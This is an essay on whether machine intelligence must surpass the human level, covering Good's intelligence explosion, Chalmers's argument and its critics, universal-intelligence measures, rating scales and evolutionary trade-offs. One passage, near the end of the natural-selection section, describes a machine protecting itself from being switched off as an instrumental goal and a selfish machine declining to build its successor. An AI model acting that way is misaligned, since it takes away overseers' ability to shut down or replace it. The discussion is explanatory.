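# Must Machine Intelligence Surpass Human Intelligence, or Is the Human Level a Peak?

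## The question and the claims it contains

Human-level AI means a machine that does all kinds of intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who have thought about computers expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expressed this expectation in a remark quoted in the online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us*. Asked whether computers would ever be as smart as humans, he suggested the answer "Yes, but only briefly."

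Machine intelligence might not surpass human intelligence, because intelligence may have drawbacks that grow with it, and humans may already be near the point where more isn't worth having. A machine that reached the human level would then be at or near the peak. A related question is whether machines would share human selfishness. Humans are the most intelligent animals, and they are also selfish and make war. If selfishness comes with intelligence, intelligent machines will have it too, but if it comes from how humans evolved, a machine with a different origin may lack it.

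"The human level" is a loose phrase because people differ in intelligence. Walsh remarks in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that human intelligence is better described as a probability distribution than as a single point. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers says a machine reaches the human level when it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and exceeds it only when it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The range between these two thresholds is wide, and a machine could stay within it for years, surpassing nearly everyone except the most intelligent people.

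### A short history

Samuel Butler forecast the supremacy of machines in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Butler compared the development of machines, from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern, with the much slower development of animals and plants. He wrote that people were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to them what intellect had been to the human race. Their supremacy was "simply a question of time". Butler relied on a trend and an analogy, and did not explain why the trend should continue past the human level. He may not have meant all of it seriously, since he signed himself "Cellarius" and closed by calling for the destruction of every machine. But he reused the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872),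 as John Osborne records in a historical note.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects the early versions of the idea that computers provide a mechanism for surpassing human intelligence. John von Neumann proposed in 1949 that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers".

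Later authors quote a passage from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An article on Gizmodo points out that people usually leave out this condition when they quote the passage.

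Good's definition assumes a machine already far above human intelligence, and he asks what it could do next. How the first such machine could be reached is a separate question, and a limit at the human level would block that step. His dates were also wrong. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978.

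Academic philosophers paid little attention until Chalmers divided the argument into steps that a critic could deny one at a time. (The "singularity" of his title is a popular name for Good's explosion.) He concluded that superintelligence would come within centuries unless something prevented it. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published twenty-six articles in response, spread over two issues and introduced by their editor, Uziel Awret (2012). In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about four authors or teams who thought an explosion likely, eleven or so who leaned that way or at least discussed it with sympathy, three mild sceptics and seven outright ones. Many of the contributors wrote by invitation, so the count is not a reliable guide to expert opinion in general. Chalmers also complained mildly that none of them had concentrated on the step he thought most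 likely to decide the matter, the proportionality thesis, which states that a gain in a designer's intelligence yields an equal gain in the intelligence of what it can design.

The best-known doubters question different claims. Kelly (2017), a technology writer, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts only runaway growth. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, though people might have to program much of them painfully by hand. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who replied to Chalmers, sees little reason to think that machines *far* beyond us are possible, but by Chalmers's account he allows for machines somewhat above us. Of these three, only Kelly rejects the claim that machines will pass us, largely because he thinks it has no clear meaning.

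The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in the same symposium, take the other side. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, takes the intelligence explosion seriously enough to describe an institute meant to make it less dangerous. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on a Princeton University blog, calls it "almost certain" that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

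### Can, will and must

"Machines will surpass human intelligence" may express any of three claims. The first is that people, or their machines, could build a machine more intelligent than any human. The second is that somebody will build one. The third is that this outcome is inevitable. The third claim implies the second, and the second implies the first, but neither implication holds in reverse.

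Chalmers separates "can" from "will" with the notion of a defeater, which is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones. A defeater might be a war, a shortage of resources, a law or a lack of interest. Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's list of futures that never arrived, which includes domed cities and mile-high buildings. Engineers could quite possibly build a mile-high tower by now, but nobody has wanted one at the price. As a hypothetical example, someone who is 95 per cent sure that superhuman machines are possible, and 80 per cent sure that no defeater will intervene if they are, should be 76 per cent sure that they will be built, which is confident but well short of the certainty that "must" implies.

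The physicist Frank Tipler, another of Chalmers's commentators, defends a strict "must". He argues that the universe has to end in a collapse, that the collapse can obey the laws of thermodynamics only if intelligent beings steer it, and that no carbon-based creature could survive the final stages. Physics would then require artificial intelligence. Chalmers replies that most physicists would question several of these steps. He adds that even if they all held, Tipler has given no reason why machines at or below the human level could not steer the collapse. Without some argument of this kind, the strict claim fails, because a nuclear war could end the manufacture of computers before machines surpassed us.

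A conditional "must" is more interesting. If human-level machines exist and people keep trying to improve them, with enough peace and money to do so, must machines surpass us? Chalmers thinks they probably will, within decades. But that conclusion requires a premise about intelligence itself.

### Peak, ceiling and plateau

The premise is the no-peak assumption: that no peak, ceiling or lasting plateau lies at or just above the human level.

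A peak is a level of intelligence beyond which more intelligence does its owner net harm, because the drawbacks grow faster than the benefits. Umbrella width has a peak too. A wider umbrella keeps off more rain, but it is heavier and catches more wind, so past a certain width its owner would be better off with a smaller one. An umbrella five metres across could still be made, even though it would be past the peak.

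The level of intelligence at which net benefit peaks may differ from one organism or machine to another, because it depends on the drawbacks intelligence has for each. Suppose that an amount of intelligence *x* brings gains of 10*x* and drawbacks of *x*². The net benefit is 24 at *x* = 4, 25 at *x* = 5 and 24 again at *x* = 6, so the peak is at 5. If the drawbacks are halved and the gains stay the same, the peak moves to 10. These figures are made up, but the general point does not depend on them.

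A ceiling is a level that nothing can exceed, whether or not exceeding it would be useful. For example, a towel on a washing line gets drier until it is completely dry, and then it cannot get any drier.

A plateau is a level at which one method of building intelligence stops improving, though another method might go further. Chalmers gives the example of simulating a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. This method would plateau at the human level, because a better simulation would be a more faithful copy, but no cleverer than the original. He expects the plateau to be short, because such copies would help people find a method that goes beyond it.

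The no-peak assumption can fail in three ways. If there is a ceiling at the human level, machines cannot surpass human intelligence at all. If there is a peak, they can, but there is no reason to go further, though somebody might do so by mistake, or might reduce the drawback and so shift the peak. A plateau only delays progress, perhaps for a long time. All three could look the same from outside for years, with machines reaching human performance and then improving very little. Establishing a ceiling would take a proof or a law of nature, and establishing a peak would take evidence of actual harm at higher levels. A plateau becomes plausible when one method stalls, but one should call it lasting only after unrelated methods have stalled too.

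*Plenty of Room Above Us* states outright the assumption that the human level is "not a natural plateau for intelligence", and attributes that level to accidents such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. These accidents may well explain why human brains stopped where they did, but they don't show that nothing else would stop a machine soon after it reached the same level.

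Good was more careful in 1962. He considered the possibility that machines might never do better than work that looks uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He called this a "ceiling" and thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In a note, he also raised the possibility of what amounts to a peak, where a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", much as a business or a country can be too large. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but Good found other explanations more acceptable. Several were anatomical, such as the suggestion that the head may be about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy.

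Walsh sees no reason to think that any limit on intelligence is either close to the human level or far above it. This seems too even-handed. Some limit probably exists, and Chalmers grants that physics may impose one. But if it could lie anywhere on a long scale, it would be a coincidence for it to lie at the level of one particular species. Even McDermott says it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Anyone who places the limit at our level therefore needs a special reason, and trade-offs are the obvious candidate.

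### Natural selection, and why the two halves belong together

In a trade-off, improving one trait worsens another. For example, a larger brain needs a larger skull, which makes birth more dangerous. In living things, natural selection settles such conflicts. Natural selection is change in a population that happens because inherited variants differ in how well they survive and copy themselves. Even if the carriers of one variant leave only 1 per cent more offspring in each generation than everyone else, the variant becomes about 145 times as common, relative to its rivals, after 500 generations.

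Selection is blind when no one chooses which variants to copy, unlike breeding or domestication, where people choose. Under blind selection, a cleverer brain spreads only if the animals that have it leave more descendants despite the extra food it needs and the risks it brings. The level at which human intelligence settled could therefore be a peak for an animal with our body and way of life but not for a machine, whose size is not limited by a birth canal.

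Natural selection matters to the question of character for a similar reason. If it favoured ancestors who grabbed resources and fought their neighbours, then greed and war are part of our inheritance, and a machine without that inheritance might be free of them. Butler had already observed that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He also expected machines to be free of jealousy and avarice, but he did not base that expectation on how they are selected.

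The two halves are connected because destructiveness may be a drawback of intelligence. Suppose that more intelligent beings always build more destructive weapons and find more occasions to use them. At some level of intelligence they would destroy things as fast as they improved them, and that level would be a peak. Machines would face the same peak if intelligence causes the destructiveness, but if our ancestry causes it, the peak applies to evolved creatures like us and a machine could surpass it.

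A peak is by definition a level beyond which more intelligence harms its owner, so a machine that prospered while ruining everyone else would not have reached one. Destructiveness limits intelligence only if it harms the destructive beings themselves or stops whoever would have built the next generation of them.

Good noticed a less violent connection, which is that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, so selfishness alone could halt the sequence of improvements. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself. He also feared that several such machines would come into conflict, and wanted eventually to have only one, controlled by the United Nations. Neither worry requires the machines to have ancestors that fought. A machine might protect itself merely because it cannot finish its task while switched off. Staying on would then be an instrumental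 goal, one sought because it helps to achieve another, and would not result from natural selection.

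## Whether minds can be ranked by intelligence

Anyone who claims that intelligence has a peak, beyond which more of it harms its owner, assumes that intelligence has levels and that one can tell which of two minds has more of it. People who claim that machines will surpass us assume this too.

### Kelly's objection

Kelly denies that intelligence has levels. He compares the usual picture, with small animals at the bottom and geniuses near the top, to the old ladder of being, on which every animal had a rung below ours. That ladder was a mistake, because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. In his view, nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence either, because they are good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, and a pocket calculator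 does arithmetic better than its owner. Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions of thought, but does not expect any one machine to do everything better than we do.

If "smarter than humans" has no meaning, neither does "humans are at the peak." Kelly does not quite accept this. Later in the same essay he asks why we couldn't be at the maximum, which requires him to set aside his own point about dimensions.

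His objection is right about some pairs of minds and wrong about others. Suppose that intelligence consists of three abilities, say reasoning, memory and planning. Mind A scores (9, 3, 5) and mind B scores (5, 8, 5). If the three abilities count equally, B is ahead by 18 to 17. If reasoning counts double, A is ahead by 26 to 23. A wins whenever reasoning has more than 1.25 times the weight of memory. Nothing about these two minds determines what the weights should be, so we can't say which is more intelligent until somebody chooses them.

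Now add mind C, which scores (10, 9, 6). C beats both A and B under any weights because it is better at all three abilities. Princeton CITP makes this point against Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, but major-league centre fielders are all better at it than the post's writer because they are far better at each skill.

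A machine need not be better at everything to rank higher. Mind D scores (100, 90, 4), so it is slightly worse than A at planning. But A ranks above D only if planning counts for more than 87 times as much as reasoning and memory together, and few people would defend such weights. *Is "Intelligence" a Simple Scalar Quantity?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar argument. It grants that intelligence is not a single quantity but replies that humans still far outclass chimpanzees, so machines could outclass us in the same way.

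So "surpass" can have a clear meaning without a single scale. A machine surpasses us if it is better than the best people at every kind of intellectual work, or at so many kinds and by so much that no reasonable weighting of abilities would put people ahead. This would probably happen one ability at a time, perhaps with no definite date on which machines surpassed us overall. A single ability can also have a peak. Memory would have one if, beyond some point, more of it did its owner net harm. Kelly may still be right that nobody will build a machine like C, but that is a prediction about engineering, and building one would disprove it.

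One reader of the Princeton post asked whether we know the components of intelligence as well as we know those of centre fielding. The question is fair because C's victory depends on which abilities are on the list. If finding buried acorns is a fourth ability, a squirrel beats C at one of the listed abilities. Most people would leave this one off, but only because finding acorns doesn't matter much to people.

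### Human-centred measures

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this worry in his comment on Chalmers. He suspected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be so human-centred that it would distort what it was meant to measure. Existing tests partly support this suspicion. The AI researcher François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence tests contain only tasks people can do, and that psychologists check the tests against things people value, such as success at school.

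People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. Good sprinters tend to be good at other sports too, so one could calculate a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person is not adapted to the surface of Venus. Similarly, *g* may be general only across the tasks that humans face, so it may not be a measure of intelligence that also applies to machines.

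Chalmers gives Dennett two answers. The first is that a human-centred measure still captures something we care about, so it would matter enormously if machines far exceeded us on it. The second is that his argument may also work with a less human-centred measure. The first answer seems right. If machines did better science, engineering and legal work than any person, it would hardly matter that the measure was human-centred.

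The second answer is incomplete until somebody supplies the measure. According to a hostile report on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), Chalmers told an audience that his argument needed only a quantity "G", somehow connected to some set of cognitive capacities. The blogger complained that Chalmers had specified neither the capacities nor the connection. The complaint has some force, because the proportionality thesis is about *equal* gains in intelligence, and one cannot tell whether two gains are equal without a measure.

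### A universal measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to supply a measure that owes nothing to human beings. IQ would not do, since an IQ score only shows where a person stands in relation to other people. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), with one term for every environment *μ* in *E*

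- *π* is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. All that matters about it is which action it chooses, given everything that has happened to it so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
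- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ is the instruction to add up all the terms, and Υ, a Greek capital upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

This is a weighted sum like the ones for A and B, but with infinitely many environments in place of three abilities. Equal weights are impossible when the list is infinite, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58.

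Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long, giving them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent P earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, for a score of about 0.116. Agent Q earns 0.5 and 1.0, for a score of about 0.094, so P ranks as more intelligent. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

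The formula has a maximum. An imaginary agent called AIXI reaches it by considering every environment it might be in, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits events so far, and choosing the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment, and no computable agent attains the maximum. The existence of a maximum is no reason to think that it is near the human level. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but thought that a brain specialised for human senses might not do so well in general, even compared with some learning programs.

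The highest scorer would not be the best at everything on Earth either. The 2014 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of our environment. Google's self-driving system would drive better than AIXI but do worse at unrelated tasks.

The measure also makes the idea of a peak awkward to state, because a higher score is by definition more success, averaged over environments. If a larger brain needed so much food that its owner usually starved, the owner would earn less reward and count as less intelligent. Asking whether intelligence can harm its owner requires measuring it separately from success, perhaps by testing reasoning or memory.

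The weights also depend on the choice of programming language (formally, a universal Turing machine), because that choice affects the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different choice could change the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) called the measure "entirely subjective". In the small example, if a new language swapped the lengths of the two programs, Agent Q would win by about 0.141 to 0.041.

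Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent beats another in the way that C beats A. However stupid an agent is, any rival that does better in one environment does worse in another, because some environment rewards the stupid choice. One agent can therefore be clearly superior to another only over a limited list of tasks, and somebody has to choose the list. For the question of whether machines will surpass us, the natural list is the intellectual work that people do, as in Chalmers's first answer.

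### No free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that one can define a superintelligence but not build one. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems of Wolpert and Macready, which imply that all algorithms do equally well averaged over every possible problem. An advantage on some problems is therefore offset by an equal disadvantage on the rest. Hoel compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other organism in every environment. Such an organism would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Kelly likewise believes that nobody can optimise every dimension of a mind at once.

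A small example shows how the theorem works. A program receives the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, every prediction rule is right for exactly four of them, so "repeat the second digit" does no better than "choose the other digit". But if 000 and 111 are each three times as likely as each of the other six strings, repeating the second digit is right two-thirds of the time and choosing the other digit only one-third.

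The no free lunch theorem depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) faults this assumption because it implies that past examples give no evidence about future ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the real-world problems we care about share a great deal of structure. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure of intelligence, because it weights environments unequally. They allow that some other theorem might limit how intelligent a computable machine can be, but they knew of none at the time.

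Taken literally, the theorem would also prove too much, since it would make a person no more intelligent than a lizard. The problems on which the lizard did better would cancel out the person's advantages. One of Hoel's readers made a similar reply, granting that there may be a boundary at which every gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but seeing no reason to think that humans are close to it.

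Hoel knows that the theorem covers all possible problems, likely or not, and prefers to rely on a looser principle, that generalists lose to specialists. Even if this principle is true, machines could still surpass us. A specialised chess program may always beat a general machine at chess, while the general machine beats every human at chess and at everything else. Hoel's organism has to defeat the best specialist in each environment, but a machine only has to defeat humans, who are generalists too. Hoel has since conceded some ground and now expects general AI equivalent to humans within his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

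### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's measure is based on results. Chollet thinks this confuses intelligence with skill. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. These allowances matter because a designer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more data. Given unlimited examples, a program that looked up the most similar situation in an enormous table could master any video game without being intelligent in any interesting sense. We can infer intelligence when a person plays chess well, because nobody is born knowing the game, but we can't infer it in the same way from a machine.

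The two approaches can rank the same systems differently. Suppose that one program gets 90 per cent of a new kind of puzzle right after a hundred examples, and another gets 95 per cent right after a million. The second is more skilful, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on Chollet's puzzle tests, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. The survey measured efficiency by cost, which is not quite the same as the practice needed, but its results suggest that such reversals could be common. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a more recent test that counts the actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar environment and compares the count with that of humans.

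Legg and Hutter had already rejected including the use of resources in the definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to counting brain tissue or computing power, but a weaker objection to counting the amount of practice needed. Fast learners score higher on Legg and Hutter's own measure because they lose less reward while finding out what to do.

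Other critics doubt that efficient learning is the whole of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence but not as a replacement for the broader notion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Neither objection rules out a machine surpassing us in efficiency by learning from fewer examples than we need. But the choice of definition can decide whether there is a plateau. If engineers keep feeding a program more data, its skill may rise for years while its efficiency stays the same. Its intelligence would then have stopped growing by Chollet's definition, but not by one based on performance.

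### The same progress on different scales

People who agreed on the order of minds by intelligence could still disagree about the distances between them. The philosopher Toby Ord separates these two problems in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and thinks far fewer people have noticed the second. An order shows only which of two systems is more intelligent, while any claim about the speed of progress depends on the size of the difference.

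Ord's example is the Elo rating used in chess. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 10/11, about 0.91. A gap of 800 points means odds of a hundred to one. Each rating corresponds to a strength, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. The rating is the logarithm of strength, apart from some constants, so each additional 400 points multiplies strength by ten.

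Now imagine a chess program that gains 400 points in its first year, 300 in its second and 200 in its third.

| | Elo rating | Strength | Expected score against the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 2000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After one year | 2400 | 10 | 0.91 |
| After two years | 2700 | 56 | 0.98 |
| After three years | 2900 | 178 | 0.99 |

The program's progress is slowing down when measured by rating. It is speeding up when measured by strength, with gains of 9, then 46, then 122, and has almost stopped when measured by expected score. All three columns describe the same program playing the same games, and Ord doubts whether there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one.

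This undermines some confident statements on both sides. Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of exponential growth in machine intelligence, "no matter how you measure it". But chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means exponentially in strength, so in chess at least, the answer depends on the measure. Kelly also quotes Kurzweil as telling him that exponential improvements in computing add levels of ability one at a time. Kelly concludes that the effort is growing explosively while the results improve slowly. That depends on how large a gain each level represents, and each new level might multiply what a system can do by ten.

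Claims of diminishing returns have the same weakness. If each doubling of computing power adds fewer rating points than the last, returns are diminishing in Elo but may be increasing in strength. Anyone making such a claim has to name a scale and explain why it matters. The number of patients cured or hours of work saved would be easier to defend than points on a test, because people want those things for their own sake. The proportionality thesis needs a similar defence, since gains that are equal in Elo are unequal in strength. Rescaling one of the abilities could even reverse the order of minds A and B by weighted total. C would still rank above both, because a higher score remains higher on any scale that keeps the order.

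A scale can create the appearance of a ceiling. A program's expected score can never exceed 1, but its rating can keep rising as it gets stronger. Ord makes the same point about reliability, noting that the percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100, but the average time between mistakes grows without limit as that percentage approaches 100. Machines' scores may level off near the top of a test because the test has no harder questions.

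A peak does not depend on the scale in this way. In the earlier example, net benefit was greatest at an intelligence of *x* = 5. Someone who measured intelligence by *x*² would put the peak at 25, but the same mind would be at the peak.

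## The trade-offs that hold human intelligence back

The strongest biological reason for thinking that human intelligence is at a peak is that any small genetic change that would make us cleverer must also have a drawback. If it had none, people with the change would probably have left more descendants, and by now everyone would have it.

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig develop this argument in their 2011 paper *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*. Writing about drugs that people take to improve memory or concentration, they objected to the assumption that more of a mental ability is always better. Geneticists had made mice learn and remember better by making their brains produce more of one kind of receptor. The change seemed trivial, yet Hills and Hertwig knew of no natural population that had it. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, the Association for Psychological Science's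 press release about the paper, makes a comparison with height, saying that being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts couldn't pump blood that high.

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) had already stated a similar idea: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. It has some large exceptions. It does not cover complicated changes, and an evolutionary disadvantage means fewer descendants, which the enhanced person may not mind.

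Hills and Hertwig think evolutionary theory makes a "supermind", enhanced in every area of thought, extremely unlikely. They base this on trade-offs within a single task and between different traits. They do not claim that the human mind is optimal or that nobody can improve it.

### Knowing when to stop

Many tasks involve deciding how long to keep at something. An employer has to decide when to stop interviewing and hire somebody, and an animal feeding at a bush has to decide when the berries are low enough to leave for another. Hills and Hertwig treat such decisions as one mathematical problem. Someone works towards a goal for *t* seconds, collects a payoff *F*(*t*), and then takes *T* seconds to switch to another goal of the same kind. The problem is to find the *t* that maximizes the payoff per second, *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*).

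In their example, *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and *T* is 5 seconds. The payoff grows quickly at first and then levels off just below 1, much as someone asked to name animals thinks of several right away and then slows down.

| Seconds spent on each goal | Payoff from each goal | Payoff per second, including switching time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
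| 10 | 0.998 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.040 |

The best moment to stop is when the rate of payoff has dropped to the average for the whole cycle, including switching time. In symbols, *F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*), where *F*′(*t*) is the rate at which the payoff is growing, here 0.6e^(−0.6*t*). With these numbers, the equation simplifies to e^(0.6*t*) = 0.6*t* + 4, which gives *t* ≈ 2.9 seconds. Both rates are then about 0.104 per second. Someone who stays for ten seconds gets nearly the full payoff from each goal but gains over a third less per second.

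A graph of the payoff per second is an upside-down U. A drug that prolongs attention should therefore help people who give up too early and hinder people who already stop at about the right time. Hills and Hertwig find this pattern in research on amphetamines, Ritalin and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. When Randall, Shneerson and File tested modafinil on student volunteers, only those with lower IQs improved. Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamine before a test of finding remote associations between words, and low scorers did better while high scorers did worse. Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter* illustrates what too much focus might be like with someone who takes a stimulant to study, gets up for a drink of water and spends the next two days replacing the leaky kitchen plumbing.

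Farah and colleagues called their study preliminary, and chance variation in scores can distort comparisons of this sort. People who score low on one day have often been unlucky and tend to do better on another day, with or without a drug, while high scorers tend to do worse. Unless researchers measure ability separately, a useless drug can appear to help the weakest and harm the strongest.

Even if the pattern is real, it shows that people can be too persistent, not that they can be too intelligent. Suppose that half the goals are dead ends that yield no reward. Someone who can't recognise a dead end does best by giving every goal 2.9 seconds, and gains a reward of 0.052 per second. Someone who recognises dead ends immediately does best by skipping them and giving each good goal 3.7 seconds, and gains 0.065 per second, 25 per cent more. Better judgement about when to stop means persisting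 longer with some goals and less with others, and nothing in the curve implies that such judgement is harmful.

Thinking faster isn't harmful in this model either. Someone who works twice as fast on the original goals, so that 0.6 becomes 1.2, should stop after 1.9 seconds and earns 0.130 per second. The payoff always grows with speed, but it never reaches 0.2 per second because even instant work would leave five seconds of switching.

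A defender of the paper could answer that better judgement and faster thinking must have drawbacks elsewhere, such as needing more brain tissue or energy, which would be a trade-off between traits.

### Gains in one trait and losses in another

Hills and Hertwig illustrate trade-offs between traits with the human pelvis, since a wider one would make birth safer but walking less efficient. They think mental abilities constrain one another in a similar way, and that natural selection has already found the best compromise, so increasing one ability further does more harm than good.

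Suppose two abilities share ten units of some resource, and performance in each is the square root of its share. With five units each, both perform at 2.24, for a total of 4.47. If the first gets seven units and the second three, the first rises by 0.41 to 2.65, but the second falls by 0.50 to 1.73. The loss is larger because of diminishing returns, which make the two units worth less to the first ability than to the second. If the gain had been larger, selection would have kept shifting resources toward the first ability.

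But near the best compromise, moving half a unit from one ability to the other lowers the total by only about 0.1 per cent, so someone could be somewhat better at one of them with almost no overall loss. The argument also depends on there being only ten units. With twelve, each ability can have six, and both improve to 2.45. So the asymmetry is a good reason to expect losses from redistributing a fixed number of units, but not from adding more.

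The evidence that abilities compete in this way is mixed. Savants have an exceptional skill in one area and perform poorly in others. Hills and Hertwig think the two are linked, because researchers have induced savant-like skills in healthy people by switching off parts of the brain with magnetic pulses. This suggests that some brain functions suppress others, but it doesn't show that every exceptional skill requires a deficit.

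The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii whose memory seemed to have "no distinct limits". Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because their expressions kept changing. He apparently noticed so much detail that he had trouble picking out what stayed the same. But he was one man with a very unusual mind, and his memory may not have caused his trouble with faces.

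Hills and Hertwig also mention that people with a large working memory, the capacity to keep several things in mind at once, often fail to hear their own name in an experiment modelled on a cocktail party. But the task is to follow one voice and ignore another, so missing the name could equally count as success.

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which is the pattern behind the common factor *g*. Strong competition between abilities would seem to produce the opposite pattern, but trade-offs could still exist, because some people may have more resources to divide among their abilities. Similarly, rich people tend to have both larger houses and more expensive cars, although anyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car. But if people's mental resources differ that much, it is clearly possible to have more than the human average.

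A journalist at Scientific American asked Hills about the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over recent decades. Hills replied that it supported his view, because the gains were mostly in the lower half of the population and "the smarter folks do not appear to be getting smarter". We would expect this pattern if the smartest people were at a peak, but also if they already had good food and schooling while others were only beginning to get them, or if the tests had too few hard questions to measure improvement at the top.

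### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offered a test for any proposed human enhancement. If the change would be an improvement, they asked, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They called this the evolutionary optimality challenge. A proposal can meet it if the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors' time, if we value something other than what selection rewards, or if evolution could not produce the trait. There are answers of all three kinds for intelligence.

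#### Changed trade-offs

The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns it uses 60 per cent. This was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 400 of them on the brain. If a brain 10 per cent larger used 10 per cent more energy, it would need another 40 kilocalories a day, or less than half a banana. A hunter-gatherer in a famine might have been unable to find that much extra food every day, but most people in rich countries would hardly notice the difference.

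The birth canal set another limit, which Caesarean sections have partly removed. Babies could have been born with smaller heads and grown more afterwards, but a longer childhood was far more dangerous for our ancestors than it is now.

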